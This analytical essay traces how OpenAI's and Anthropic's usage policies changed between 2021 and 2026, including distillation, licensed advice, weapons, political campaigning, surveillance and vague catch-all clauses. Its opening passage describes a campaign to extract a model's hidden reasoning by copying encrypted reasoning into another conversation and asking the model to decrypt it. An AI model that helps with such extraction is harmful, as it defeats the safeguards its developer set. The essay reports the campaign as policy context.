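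Three weeks before it published this section, OpenAI disclosed a campaign to extract such reasoning. Infobae (2026) reports that the campaign began at low volume on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI recorded 16,000 requests that fitted an extraction pattern, from more than 4,000 accounts. It then found a related group of more than 15,000 users and had stopped all their activity by 28 July. One of the operators' methods was to copy encrypted reasoning from one conversation and ask the model to decrypt it in another. They did not break OpenAI's encryption or get into its databases.

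Playtech's *OpenAI, supărat că altcineva i-a „copiat tema”* (2026) reports that OpenAI linked a core part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, but could not attribute all of it to one organisation. Moonshot had not publicly answered the accusation when the news site The Register covered it.

According to Infobae, the campaign hastened the new rules. The timing fits, but OpenAI's summary of the changes doesn't mention the campaign. OpenAI calls the section a clarification, which is mostly fair. Engadget's *OpenAI suddenly thinks intellectual property theft is not cool, actually* covered an earlier dispute over DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. OpenAI's terms of service already barred users from training their own models on its outputs, and OpenAI and Microsoft were closing accounts they suspected of distillation.

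The 2025 usage policy also prohibited "circumventing our safeguards", which describes the July campaign well. The campaign was therefore already "covered by general wording", and OpenAI had suspended or restricted accounts before it published the new section. The ban on training was new to the usage policy, but OpenAI's contracts already included it.

The extra detail settles some questions. Mondaq's *Navigating Training, Improving And Competition Restrictions In Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agreements* discusses whether a ban on using an AI system to develop a competing product extends to text the system has already produced. OpenAI now covers both the system and its output. But the word "substitutes" creates a new doubt. Suppose a shop pays OpenAI to sort its customers' emails, then uses the sorted emails to train a small model that does the job more cheaply. The shop isn't competing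 with OpenAI in any ordinary sense, but it intends its model as a substitute for OpenAI's service. A literal reader would call this a violation unless the shop's contract allows it.

OpenAI says the section is needed for safety because distillation can transfer a model's capabilities without its safeguards. This doesn't explain the section's scope very well, since a rival that added excellent safeguards would still be in violation, while a customer that trained a dangerous model for a purpose OpenAI doesn't serve might not be. A commercial motive fits the wording better, though OpenAI may have had both aims. Engadget found the company's complaints hard to take seriously because authors and others had sued it for training on their work without consent.

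OpenAI may also want more control over who reaches its models. It now requires approval for services that pass on direct access, such as the model routers Infobae mentions, but this requirement is much narrower than the 2021 review. Developers don't need approval just to build a model into an app, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026).

### From giving advice to building tools that give it

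In 2023 OpenAI had separate rules for law, finance and health. In October 2025 it prohibited the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional, and gave legal and medical advice as examples. Some people took this to mean ChatGPT would stop answering such questions. Karan Singhal, OpenAI's head of health AI, denied this in a post quoted in remio's *Decoding the New OpenAI Policy*. He wrote that the terms had not changed and that the model's behaviour was the same.

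Lawyers mostly saw the clause as protection for OpenAI. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* describes it as an attempt to limit liability, and Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* treats it as a way to shift responsibility to users. But the wording was awkward for a product that many people use to ask about their own symptoms and contracts.

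In 2026 OpenAI changed the prohibited act to "building or offering AI tools that provide others with tailored advice" of this kind. It also barred users from stating or implying that the AI has professional credentials. The table compares the two versions for cases where the advice requires a licence and no professional is involved.

| Use | October 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A tenant asks ChatGPT about her own lease | Unclear | Not covered |
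| She uses ChatGPT to write advice on her neighbour's lease | Covered | Probably not covered |
| A company sells a chatbot that advises tenants | Covered | Covered |
| The company calls its chatbot a qualified lawyer | Covered as advice or deceit | Named |

The new wording is therefore narrower for individuals and more explicit for companies. The sentence on credentials resembles California's Assembly Bill 489, which bars developers from suggesting that an AI system has a medical licence. It took effect on 1 January 2026, more than ten months before OpenAI's revision takes effect. The law may have influenced the wording, but the dates alone don't show that it did. OpenAI doesn't mention the licensed-advice change in the changelog or in its summary of the revision.

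### What the changelog leaves out

The changes since 2021 include all six kinds of amendment.

| Kind of amendment | OpenAI's changes |
|---|---|
| New category | Nine kinds of content in 2021; training substitute models in 2026 |
| New example of an old category | Sextortion, beside grooming, in 2026 |
| Move or merger | Application and content rules in 2023; rules for different products in 2025 |
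| Narrowing | Licensed advice in 2026 |
| Deletion | "Military and warfare" in 2024; adult content in general by October 2025 |
| New approval requirement | National security and intelligence by October 2025; law enforcement and direct access to models in 2026 |

The end of prior approval in 2022 probably affected developers more than any other change, but it doesn't fit any of the six because it removed a requirement.

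OpenAI's changelog is an unreliable record of what the company removed from its policies. OpenAI described the removal of the military clause as an improvement in clarity. In 2021 it had said it hoped to allow some of the content it was banning. The 2025 policy no longer has a general ban on adult content, but no changelog entry records when that ban ended. OpenAI also rarely gives reasons in the changelog, and may describe a change as a clarification without indicating whether a complaint, a lawsuit or a new business plan prompted it.

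OpenAI also edits its usage policies without recording the changes in its changelog. In early October 2025, the new policy contained a promise to hold people accountable for "appropriate use" of OpenAI's services. OpenAI had corrected this to "inappropriate use" by 7 November. ConductAtlas detected edits in May and June 2026 that are also missing from the changelog, although the May edit affected only the language menu. Edits like these are harmless, but the rewording of the licensed-advice rule is more serious because it changes what people may do.

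The changelog does not date its entries consistently. The 2025 entry has the date the policy took effect, 29 October, although the policy was online by 3 October. The 2026 entry has the date of publication, a month before the policy takes effect. Anyone using the changelog to work out whether OpenAI acted before or after a scandal could be wrong by several weeks.

Some of OpenAI's rules are outside the usage policy. The policy prohibits "political campaigning" and links to a help page with the details. These include a ban on writing campaign messages for particular individuals or groups, even if a person reviews each message before it goes out. The changelog covers the usage policy, so OpenAI could change these details without adding an entry.

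## Anthropic's usage policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic keeps the full text of its past policies online, so readers can look for removals that a changelog like OpenAI's might omit. The oldest in its archive appears to be the Acceptable Use Policy of 15 September 2023. Later versions took effect on 6 June 2024 and 15 September 2025. Anthropic announced the latest on 8 October 2026, with an effective date of 12 November.

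### From one weapons item to six

In 2023 Anthropic had a single item on weapons, in a section on illegal and highly regulated goods, which told customers not to "design, market, help distribute or utilize" weapons, explosives, dangerous materials or other systems designed to hurt or kill people. The June 2024 version added producing and modifying weapons but left out using them. A separate item against facilitating violence still covered anyone who planned to shoot a person, but not someone who had Claude aim a gun at targets on an empty range, which the 2023 wording had prohibited. Anthropic probably didn't intend to allow this, and its announcement of the 2024 changes doesn't mention weapons.

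ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* reproduces the four items on weapons in the September 2025 version. The first kept most of the old wording. The other three covered processes for weaponizing and delivering weapons, evading the legal controls on acquiring weapons or their precursors, and developing high-yield explosives or biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic explained several of its 2025 changes when it announced them, but it did not explain why it named chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in its policy. Infobae's *Anthropic pone límites a la IA Claude* (2025) notes that this change followed the extra protections introduced with the Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025, which aimed to make it harder to get the model's help with such weapons. The policy change may be connected to those earlier technical measures.

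Anthropic also removed marketing and distribution from the first item in 2025. A licensed gun shop that used Claude to write its adverts would have broken the 2024 policy, but not the weapons items in the 2025 version. The 2026 version prohibits selling weapons only where the sale is illegal or evades regulation. Anthropic therefore relaxed its rules on selling weapons and made its rules on developing them more detailed.

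The 2026 version has six items. Anthropic now explicitly prohibits software and components for operating weapons, including targeting and fire control, as well as mounting weapons on drones, vehicles or other unmanned platforms. It also explicitly prohibits planning the deployment of a biological or nuclear weapon, and making a biological or chemical agent more lethal or transmissible.

According to Mynet's *Anthropic'ten Claude kararı*, which cites The Verge, Anthropic said it had always prohibited weapons development but had seen several attempts to use Claude to write guidance and control software for weapons. La Opinión's *Anthropic actualiza las reglas de Claude y prohíbe el maltrato extremo* (2026) gives much the same explanation. Anthropic's claim that the ban is old is fairly well supported. The table shows how fully the previous version of the policy covered some of the uses Anthropic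 named in 2025 and 2026.

| Use | Named in | Coverage in the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| Making a nerve agent | 2025 | Covered by general wording |
| Making a high-yield explosive | 2025 | Named, as "explosives" |
| Evading export controls to buy missile parts | 2025 | Covered only by a catch-all, "any illegal activity" |
| Writing guidance software for a missile | 2026 | Covered by general wording |
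| Fitting a gun to a delivery drone | 2026 | Covered by general wording |
| Running software that selects human targets | 2026 | Covered by general wording outside the weapons items |

The last grade relies on the rules against facilitating violence and against battlefield management. Both rules appear in the 2024 and 2026 versions, so they presumably applied in between.

The 2026 revision therefore looks like the kind of clarification that Kaplow's analysis predicts once a harm becomes frequent. The evidence is incomplete, because Anthropic didn't say in explaining the change how many attempts there were or whether it closed the accounts. But under the old wording an engineer could have argued in good faith that code is not a weapon, and the new wording rules out that argument.

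One edit seems to widen the prohibition as well as clarify it. Until 2026, the general phrase at the end of the main item covered systems designed to harm people. It now covers systems "designed to deliver lethal or destructive force". A drone built to ram unoccupied radio masts was a doubtful case under the old phrase but is much more clearly covered by the new one.

The added detail also raises new doubts about what is prohibited. The sixth item prohibits modifying, designing or testing "biological or chemical agents" to adjust properties such as their lethality or environmental persistence. Read literally, this stops a chemist from using Claude to design a weedkiller that breaks down faster in soil. Anthropic probably wouldn't object, since the section's heading is about weapons, but the section has no exception for legitimate research like the one in the policy's rules on computer intrusion.

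The policy names software, but that doesn't settle whether it prohibits camera-tracking code that would suit both a film crew and a bomb-maker. Lawful arms makers get no exception. A rifle manufacturer can use Claude for payroll but not to design a trigger, because the policy restricts particular uses rather than whole industries.

### Political campaigning

Anthropic's political rules became stricter in 2024 and then looser in 2025 and 2026. The 2023 ban on political campaigning and lobbying applied only to businesses. In 2024 Anthropic merged its business rules with its rules for everyone and prohibited promoting "a particular political candidate, party, issue or position". This prohibited a resident from asking Claude to write a letter to her local paper in favour of a cycle lane, which the 2023 political rules did not prohibit.

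Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) presents these changes as clearer definitions of activities that the company had "consistently prohibited". An update to the company's *Preparing for global elections in 2024* likewise refers to "greater clarity", and its help article *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy (now “Usage Policy”)* calls the revision "policy refinements". These descriptions are fair for a lobbying firm, but for the teacher the revision was a new prohibition.

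Anthropic later said it had adopted the broad ban because nobody knew how AI-generated content would affect democratic processes. Users complained that the ban hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. In 2025 Anthropic narrowed the ban to deceptive or disruptive uses and targeting voters with personalised messages.

In 2026 Anthropic also removed the blanket ban on personalised targeting. Engadget's *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'* (2026) explains that the ban could have blocked harmless work such as translating voter guides or sending ballot cure notices, which tell people how to correct a mistake on their ballot. Business Today points out that deceptive targeting and misuse of personal data remain prohibited.

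| Use | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A private person argues for a cycle lane | Allowed | Prohibited | Allowed | Allowed |
| A consulting firm writes one honest leaflet for all voters | Prohibited | Prohibited | Allowed | Allowed |
| The firm tailors honest letters to individual voters | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited | Allowed |
| The firm invents quotations from an opponent | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |

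The examples of translation and ballot notices don't fully explain the change, because Anthropic could have kept the ban and made exceptions for both. Instead, the policy now allows a firm to send 50,000 voters individual letters tailored to each recipient's age, job and worries, if the letters are honest and the firm follows the rules on personal data. A firm that monitors people's browsing without their consent to write the letters breaks the surveillance rules.

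OpenAI still forbids personalised campaign messages. Anthropic and OpenAI both prohibit lying to voters, but they disagree about whether personalising an honest message is harmful in itself.

These changes illustrate Hart's point that people who write rules in advance haven't yet decided how much they value what the rules would prevent. Anthropic chose to prohibit too much at first, then relaxed the ban as users showed it what the ban kept them from doing. That is a reasonable way to deal with an unfamiliar risk, but it prohibited ordinary political writing for more than a year, including during the 2024 US election.

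### Fake accounts and influence operations

Anthropic's earlier rules on organised deception were spread across several sections. In 2023 it prohibited "coordinated inauthentic behavior", which usually means groups of fake accounts working together. The 2024 version didn't use that phrase, but it had rules on fake personas under misinformation, fake reviews under fraud, and smear campaigns under politics.

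In 2026 Anthropic gathered such rules into a section called "Do Not Engage in Deceptive Campaigns or Artificial Activity". Hindustan Times quotes Anthropic's explanation that the section covers deception of any kind, "whether political or commercial". It now includes both a hotel chain's made-up satisfied guests and a government's made-up angry citizens. The section also covers people who build or sell tools for such campaigns, and those who hide who paid for a message meant to influence the public or officials.

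Anthropic again cited recent misuse as its reason. РБК-Україна's *Anthropic заборонила ображати Claude* reports that state media, propaganda organisations and private firms had used Claude to run bot networks and publish fake news on websites. The Insider's *Anthropic запретила грубое общение с ИИ Claude* adds that in September 2026, before announcing the new section, Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked four accounts belonging to staff and contractors of Russian state media. It had also found a Russia-linked operation that produced pro-Russian and anti-French material in the Central African Republic.

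Anthropic closed accounts used for state propaganda before it wrote the new section, which suggests that it thought its existing rules already covered at least some of this conduct.

One of the six items prohibits a new method, which is manipulating the sources that search engines or AI systems draw on by seeding them with content that misrepresents who wrote it or how independent it is. Suppose a mattress company uses Claude to create forty review sites, each with a different invented owner, so that chatbots will find apparently independent recommendations. The 2024 policy explicitly prohibited fake reviews, and its rule on fake personas covered the invented owners. But if the sites carried accurate articles about sleep instead of reviews, only the rule on personas would have applied.

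That rule prohibited creating fake personas to mislead people about the origin of content "without consent or legal right". The company could have argued that an invented person has no consent to give. This argument is weak because the qualification fits the impersonation of real organisations much better, but the 2026 wording avoids it altogether. Seeding sources is therefore best graded as "covered by general wording".

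The merger is also incomplete. Anthropic left a rule on impersonation and fake personas in its disinformation section, although the rule largely repeats the first item of the new section. That rule makes an exception for clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction, which the new section lacks. The missing exception probably makes no difference, since the new item applies only to people who intend to mislead.

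### Surveillance and police work

Since 2023, Anthropic's usage policy has prohibited tracking people without their consent and has given battlefield management and predictive policing as examples. In 2024, Anthropic also prohibited using biometric data to infer traits such as race or religious belief, building systems that recognise emotions, and identifying content for a government to censor.

Anthropic announced the first two under the heading "Clearer privacy protections", but they were mostly new prohibitions. The 2023 version prohibited facial recognition for tracking people, but nothing in it clearly covered, for example, a shop that guesses its customers' moods from their faces. The biometric list has the same traits, in the same order, as the EU's AI Act, which the European Parliament had approved two months before the announcement. This match is good evidence that the law influenced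 the amendment, and Anthropic mentioned changing laws among its reasons for revising the policy.

By 2026 Anthropic had relaxed two of its older rules. It now allows emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons, as the AI Act does. In 2024 it prohibited all scoring of people's trustworthiness or social behaviour, but the current ban applies only to scoring "without notification or their consent". A house-swapping site may therefore use Claude to rate its members' reliability if they have agreed to it.

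Anthropic's rules for police changed more than the company suggested. In 2023 and 2024, it prohibited every law enforcement application except back-office work and some data analysis, such as analysis to find missing persons. These exceptions applied only to US agencies in 2023, and Anthropic extended them to other countries in 2024.

The current version replaces the general ban on police use, which had listed exceptions, with a list of prohibited uses. These include deciding or suggesting whom to investigate, arrest or charge, and any application that impairs civil liberties. Police work that the policy does not mention is therefore no longer prohibited by default. For example, the 2024 policy probably prohibited a detective from asking Claude for questions to put to a burglary witness, because this fell outside the exceptions. Nothing in the current list clearly prohibits it.

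This reversal probably dates from 2025, when Anthropic rewrote the police rules and said it was not changing what they allowed. If so, the claim was true of the familiar cases but doubtful for police work that no version of the policy mentions. Anthropic also said in 2025 that its extra requirements for high-risk uses, such as review by a qualified person, apply to consumer-facing outputs and not to dealings between businesses. This clarification has better support, because the 2024 policy already limited mandatory review to material for consumers or the public and to decisions about individuals.

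In 2026 Anthropic also specified that tracking includes analyzing data already collected, and prohibited improving surveillance tools. It added exceptions for activities such as fraud detection with customers' consent, content moderation, legal research and journalism.

The exception for journalism is hard to apply. Suppose a reporter uses Claude to work out from leaked flight records where a minister's private jet has been. The section prohibits using previously collected data to track a person's property without consent. It exempts journalism unless the journalism is "used for the purposes prohibited above". If tracking the jet is one of those purposes, the exception doesn't help the reporter. Anthropic may have meant to exclude only journalism used as a cover for harassment or police surveillance, but a newspaper couldn't be sure of that from the wording.

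### Government customers and the 2026 dispute

Anthropic can agree to different restrictions with certain government customers if it judges that the contract and its safeguards sufficiently limit the potential harm. It has given foreign intelligence analysis as an example. It is unclear when Anthropic added this exception, because the company has archived two versions of the policy dated 6 June 2024 and only one contains it. Anthropic presumably added the exception later and kept the old date.

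In February 2026 Anthropic's negotiations with the US Department of War broke down. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* supported all lawful national security uses of Claude except mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The company considered current models too unreliable for such weapons. Hegseth announced that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that can restrict the use of a supplier's products in defence contracts. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) dates the designation to 27 February. Anthropic promised to challenge any designation in court.

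ConductAtlas describes the dispute as one over restrictions in the usage policy, but the two uses that Anthropic refused are much narrower than the policy's public list, which prohibits designing any weapon and tracking anyone without consent. If Anthropic meant what it said, it was willing to set aside much of that list for lawful military work. People who read only the public policy could learn that exceptions were possible, but not which ones Anthropic would refuse to make.

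### Cruelty toward the models

The 2026 policy also prohibits "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". Earlier rules had protected some non-humans, such as the 2023 ban on instructions for violence against animals, but they addressed harm that would happen outside the conversation. The new rule addresses the possibility that a user's conversation with a model harms the model itself.

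Anthropic doesn't claim that Claude can suffer. When it first let some models end abusive conversations, in August 2025, it said it was highly uncertain about their moral status and wanted easy ways to reduce the risk in case their welfare matters. *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), an analysis by the intellectual property firm Marks & Clerk, also treats the rule as a precaution. Kat Tenbarge, a journalist quoted in Engadget, objected that technology companies would moderate violence against AI before violence against women and minorities. Anthropic does prohibit harassment and sexual violence in the same section, so her complaint applies better to the industry's enforcement than to this list.

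Anthropic said in its announcement that the rule is for extreme cases with no discernible purpose, and that it excludes ordinary frustration, criticism, dark creative themes, testing and research. The policy itself doesn't list these exclusions and limits the ban only with the words "sustained and needless". A novelist who spends a week having Claude play a prisoner under brutal interrogation has a purpose, so the cruelty isn't needless. It's less clear whether the ban covers a bored teenager who insults Claude every evening.

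Ending the conversation will remain the main response to cruelty toward Claude, and the user can immediately start another one. The Insider reports that Anthropic did not specify whether it would also use other penalties, such as bans. Marks & Clerk warns that companies with chatbots built on Claude could be put at risk by their users' behaviour. A shop might then have to prohibit cruelty to its assistant in its own terms. Marks & Clerk nevertheless expects Anthropic's rule to have less practical effect than the headlines suggest.

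The ban covered behavior that the older policies did not. Its timing was unusual because Anthropic had let its models act against abusive users more than a year before it prohibited the abuse.

Engadget connects the ban with a project known as the "AI torture chamber", whose maker provoked chatbots into making desperate pleas after researchers described a "pain axis" in AI models. Anthropic didn't mention the project. The conversation-ending feature is a better explanation, since it shows that the company had been concerned for at least a year.

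### Rules that stayed the same

Anthropic's section on sexually explicit content has the same four items in 2024 and 2026. They prohibit depicting or requesting sex acts, generating content about fetishes or fantasies, depicting or promoting incest or bestiality, and engaging in erotic chats. The only edit changed "the usage of" to "using" in the introductory phrase.

This is probably because the items are so broad. A ban on depicting sex acts covers a romance novel, a deepfake of a sex act and a sexual conversation with a companion chatbot, so new ways of producing such material don't require new wording. The same breadth means that Anthropic also prohibits a good deal of harmless fiction.

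Hart's account suggested that rules on deception would need more revision than rules on the sexual exploitation of children. Anthropic's history only partly supports this. Anthropic also revised its rules on children, which now explicitly cover AI-generated material and fiction. But those edits mostly clarified a prohibition that was already nearly total, whereas Anthropic changed its mind about which political messages count as harmful. When it first listed intimate images made without consent by name, it put them in another section and did not change its four rules on explicit content.

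## Catch-all clauses and how they are used

Anthropic has hardly had to revise its four items on explicit content because each is so broad. A catch-all clause can be even broader because it often isn't limited to a particular subject. OpenAI and Anthropic both have several catch-alls but keep adding named items, few of which they would need if catch-alls worked perfectly.

All 30 policies that Klyman collected contain at least one catch-all clause, a ban on generating content that breaks the law. OpenAI and Anthropic have used five kinds of catch-all clauses.

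| Kind | Example | What it can cover | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example marker | Anthropic: "This includes" | Unlisted uses that fit the heading | Uses outside the heading |
| General words after a list | Anthropic: "or other systems" | Things similar to the listed ones | Things of a different kind |
| Outside law | Anthropic: "any other applicable laws" | Anything illegal where the user is | Harms that are still lawful |
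| General harm standard | OpenAI in 2024: no harm to "yourself or others" | Lawful and unlawful harms | Uses that people don't agree are harmful |
| Reserved discretion | OpenAI: "all rights to withhold access" | Any use OpenAI reasonably considers dangerous | Gives users no notice of what to avoid |

### What each kind can cover

When a policy introduces examples with a phrase like "This includes", the heading above them determines what else the section covers. Anthropic uses the phrase under "Do Not Compromise Critical Infrastructure", so the section covers an attack on a dam, which it doesn't list, but not a new kind of scam. Writer, which sells language models to businesses, puts "This includes, for example" after "Harmful, abusive or fraudulent activities", a heading that covers almost anything objectionable.

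Under the canon of *ejusdem generis*, general words at the end of a list usually cover only things similar to the listed items, but a drafter can write a separate test for what they cover. OpenAI ends its list on child sexual abuse with "other usage or behaviour that supports the sexual abuse or exploitation of children". Those words cover using ChatGPT to help an abuser hide from the police, even though that has little in common with grooming or making abuse images.

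When a clause prohibits any use that breaks the law, it covers a newly banned use from the day the statute takes effect, and the developer doesn't have to edit anything. But a harm can become common long before a legislature bans it, and until then the clause doesn't cover it.

Anthropic's clause also refers to the law of the user's own jurisdiction, so the same request can break the policy in one country and not in another. In a country where insulting the president is a crime, a user who asks Claude for a satirical poem about the president violates both the law and Anthropic's policy, though Anthropic presumably does not want to enforce the policy in such cases. Some developers write such laws directly into their policies. Klyman found that Baidu and DeepSeek prohibit content "damaging the honor and interests of the state", and traced the restriction to Chinese regulatory guidance.

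A general harm standard also covers lawful harms. OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix defended the January 2024 rules by calling "Don't harm others" a principle that is "broad yet easily grasped", according to EEDesignIt's *OpenAI Changes ‘Military and Warfare’ Usage Ban Wording*. People readily accept this principle but disagree about whether a boxing lesson, a payday loan or an army recruitment leaflet harms others.

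Broad rewording can also hide a deletion. Bai described the new universal rules as the existing restrictions rephrased with added examples, and did not mention that the military clause was gone.

OpenAI has since dropped the general harm standard from its usage policy but kept it in its contract with individual users, which forbids using its services for "any illegal, harmful, or abusive activity". The channel's owner could therefore still break the contract by planning the underwater breath-holding contest on a personal account, even though the current usage policy does not clearly prohibit it.

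The broadest catch-all clauses are those that reserve discretion for the developer. OpenAI's October 2025 policy already included the sentence about withholding access. Under its terms for individuals, OpenAI can also suspend or close an account if it determines that the account's use "could cause risk or harm" to anyone. The terms list this separately from breaking the rules, so a user can lose access without having violated anything. In its usage policy, Anthropic instead claims the power to act when it suspects that a user "may have violated" the policy. This lowers the evidence Anthropic needs but doesn't widen the range of conduct it can object to.

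A developer's discretion should not count as prior coverage of a harm. If it did, OpenAI's policy would already cover every harm anyone could discover, and no amendment could fill a gap. A general harm standard is nearly as broad, so a harm that falls under that standard alone should be graded no higher than "covered only by a catch-all."

### Enforcement before the conduct had a name

Few public cases exist of a developer using general wording to act against conduct it had not yet named, and the two best candidates are both from 2026. OpenAI shut down the campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning in July, almost three months before it published a rule that mentions such reasoning. Anthropic disclosed in September that it had blocked accounts linked to Russian state media, and announced its section on deceptive campaigns in October.

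Each company already had fairly specific wording to rely on, so neither case is a pure example of enforcing a catch-all clause. It is also unclear which clause either company applied.

Developers publish little about enforcement of any kind. Klyman cites a 2024 review of 14 developers. Ten disclosed some general details about enforcement, but only eight disclosed whether users could appeal, and seven disclosed whether they gave users reasons. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its policy for generative AI. These figures are more than two years old, and some companies may have become more open since.

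Contracts help keep disputes out of public view. OpenAI's terms send most disputes with individual users to arbitration, unless the user opts out within 30 days of creating an account. Arbitrators don't usually publish their decisions, so even a user who won an argument about the meaning of "harmful" would leave no precedent for others. Developers also have reasons to stay silent, such as protecting users' privacy and not teaching people how to avoid detection. The shortage of public cases is therefore weak evidence of how often developers use their catch-alls.

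### Vagueness and *Johnson v. United States*

Critics of catch-alls object that people can't obey a rule if they can't tell what it prohibits. American courts apply this principle to criminal law, as the Supreme Court did in *Johnson v. United States* (2015).

Samuel Johnson, who had a long criminal record, pleaded guilty to possessing a firearm illegally. The usual maximum sentence was ten years, but a federal statute set a minimum of fifteen for anyone with three earlier convictions for violent felonies or serious drug offences. Its definition of a violent felony included burglary, arson, extortion, crimes using explosives, and any crime that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury". Prosecutors argued that this residual clause covered Johnson's earlier conviction for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun, and the trial court sentenced him to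 fifteen years.

The Supreme Court reversed the sentence and struck down the clause. Justice Scalia wrote for the majority that a criminal law is unconstitutional if it is too vague to give ordinary people fair notice or has so few standards that it invites arbitrary enforcement. The residual clause had both defects because it combined two uncertainties.

Judges had to imagine the "ordinary case" of the crime and estimate its risk, rather than assess how dangerous Johnson's own conduct had been. An earlier case on attempted burglary had produced two accounts of the ordinary case, and nothing in the clause favoured either. The majority imagined a homeowner chasing the burglar and a violent encounter following, while Scalia, dissenting, imagined someone shouting "Who's there?" from a window and the burglar running away.

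Judges also had to decide how much risk was enough by comparing the crime before them with four named crimes, which themselves vary widely in risk. Extortion, for example, can involve threatening to beat a victim or mailing a letter that threatens to reveal a secret. The Supreme Court had interpreted the clause four times since 2007 without finding a test that worked generally.

The government replied that some crimes obviously fell within the clause. Scalia answered that a few clear cases don't make a vague law constitutional. The Court had once struck down a ban on "unjust or unreasonable" grocery prices, although charging a thousand dollars for a pound of sugar would plainly have been both. He denied that the ruling threatened the many other laws that use phrases such as "substantial risk", because those laws generally concern what a person did on a particular occasion and almost none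 attach the phrase to a confusing list. He wrote that "shades of red" is clear by itself, but not when it follows a list containing fire-engine red, light pink, maroon and navy blue.

OpenAI's "Empower people" list prohibits such things as manipulation and exploitation, but it also includes an example unlike the others, lobbying, without requiring that it be dishonest. If a truthful letter to a senator belongs in this class, readers will find it hard to say what else does. A charity's fundraising appeal and a mattress advert also try to change someone's mind. The list would be easier to extend to new cases if OpenAI moved lobbying somewhere else.

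OpenAI's power to act when a use "could cause risk or harm" has only one of the two defects identified in *Johnson*. It sets no minimum amount of risk, so it could cover even a shop that uses ChatGPT to describe its kitchen knives. It avoids the other defect because it concerns what the user is actually doing, so nobody has to imagine an ordinary case. Automatic filters may bring that defect back, however, because their designers often have to estimate the danger of a typical request without knowing who will send it.

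### Selective enforcement and lost projects

A vague rule also gives the people who enforce it more room to treat similar users differently. Klyman expects AI developers to repeat the problems of social media companies, whose critics accuse them of enforcing rules against Muslims, people of colour and dissidents while amplifying far-right content. He bases this prediction on another industry and has no comparable figures for AI. But general wording would make such bias hard to detect, since a suspended user can't point to a fixed standard that others violated without being punished.

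Under OpenAI's terms, the company does not waive its right to enforce a provision by failing to enforce it earlier. Someone who has used ChatGPT in the same way for two years without objection from OpenAI can't infer that the use is allowed.

Cautious users may abandon projects that the developer would have permitted. Meta's licence for Llama 2 prohibits activities that "present a risk of death or bodily harm", including the operation of heavy machinery, a term it doesn't define. Klyman points out that a robotics company could plausibly violate this rule by using the model to turn spoken instructions into robot commands. He also cites a finding that none of seven major developers had a comprehensive exemption for researchers. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter against disproportionate enforcement in such cases.

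These examples show that the wording could deter legitimate work, but they don't show how much it has deterred. A clearly worded rule can also discourage harmless uses if it is broad. Anthropic's 2024 ban on promoting a political position was a named item rather than a catch-all, and users complained that it hindered civic education.

### How far the objections apply to a contract

The rule in *Johnson* limits governments, while a usage policy is a private contract. Johnson also faced at least fifteen years in prison, whereas most people who lose a chatbot account can open one with a competitor. The Supreme Court has since struck down a similar clause in deportation law, which is civil, so the principle isn't limited to criminal punishment. But only a government can deport someone, and deportation is far more serious than losing an account.

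A freelance translator who does all her work in ChatGPT might still lose several clients during a mistaken suspension. OpenAI's terms limit its liability to $100 or what she paid for the service in the previous twelve months, whichever is greater. The objection about notice is therefore weaker for contracts than for criminal law, but it applies to both.

An arbitrator could also read "harmful" narrowly instead of striking the clause down. In *Johnson*, Justice Thomas thought the Court could have ruled for the defendant by ordinary interpretation, because merely possessing a short-barrelled shotgun was not a violent felony under the clause in that case. Under OpenAI's usage policy, a user could also dispute whether OpenAI's decision was reasonable, because the policy allows it to withhold access only where it "reasonably" believes this is necessary. The power in the terms for individuals has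 no such qualification and depends on what OpenAI determines.

Appeals may also give users notice of what a catch-all clause prohibits. OpenAI lets users appeal if they think it has made a mistake, and promises to "work to make things right". An appeal can restore an account, but it informs only a person who has already lost access, and only if the company explains its decision. Other users learn nothing unless the company publishes the result. Social media companies regularly publish reports on enforcing their rules, and an AI developer could similarly publish short, anonymous summaries of decisions made under its catch-all clauses.

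Published examples are more useful because people can read them before they act. Anthropic's rules on high-risk uses list kinds of medical advice that a qualified person must review, followed by "non-exhaustive examples" of work that needs no review. An app needs a reviewer to diagnose a patient from her own test results, but not to explain how a thyroid treatment works. Adding examples of permitted uses to a list of prohibitions leaves fewer doubtful cases. Some of Anthropic's universal prohibitions have exceptions that help in this way, but most do not.

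Without a catch-all clause, people can read a list of prohibited uses to find harmful ones it leaves out. If the list prohibited only fake reviews, the mattress company could publish articles about sleep under forty invented names, and its lawyer could advise it in advance that this was safe. The objections to catch-alls are good reasons for developers to explain them better and report how they use them, but not strong reasons to drop them.

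### Why developers still add named items

Kaplow's analysis provides part of the answer. Specific rules save work once cases become frequent, and they are easier to follow. Ease of following matters even where enforcement is weak, because most users, as Klyman observes, are not bad actors, and they may follow a policy that nobody enforces.

Developers also use their policies to build their models. Klyman quotes OpenAI's statement that it reduced certain prohibited content, such as inappropriate erotic material, in GPT-4's training data. The risks that Meta said it trained Llama 2 to reduce correspond to the prohibitions in the model's licence. Engineers need examples for this work, and a filter for the glorification of violence requires different examples from a filter for malware. Examples of "harm" in general are harder to collect, although researchers have trained models on general principles.

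A named item can set conditions as well as forbid things. OpenAI's *Service Terms* include rules for Prompt-to-Voice, which creates synthetic voices from written descriptions. Customers may not reproduce a person's voice without express consent, must disclose that the speech is AI-generated, and must leave OpenAI's indicators of AI origin in place. They must also impose these requirements on their own users. Customers could not work out these duties from a rule against harming others.

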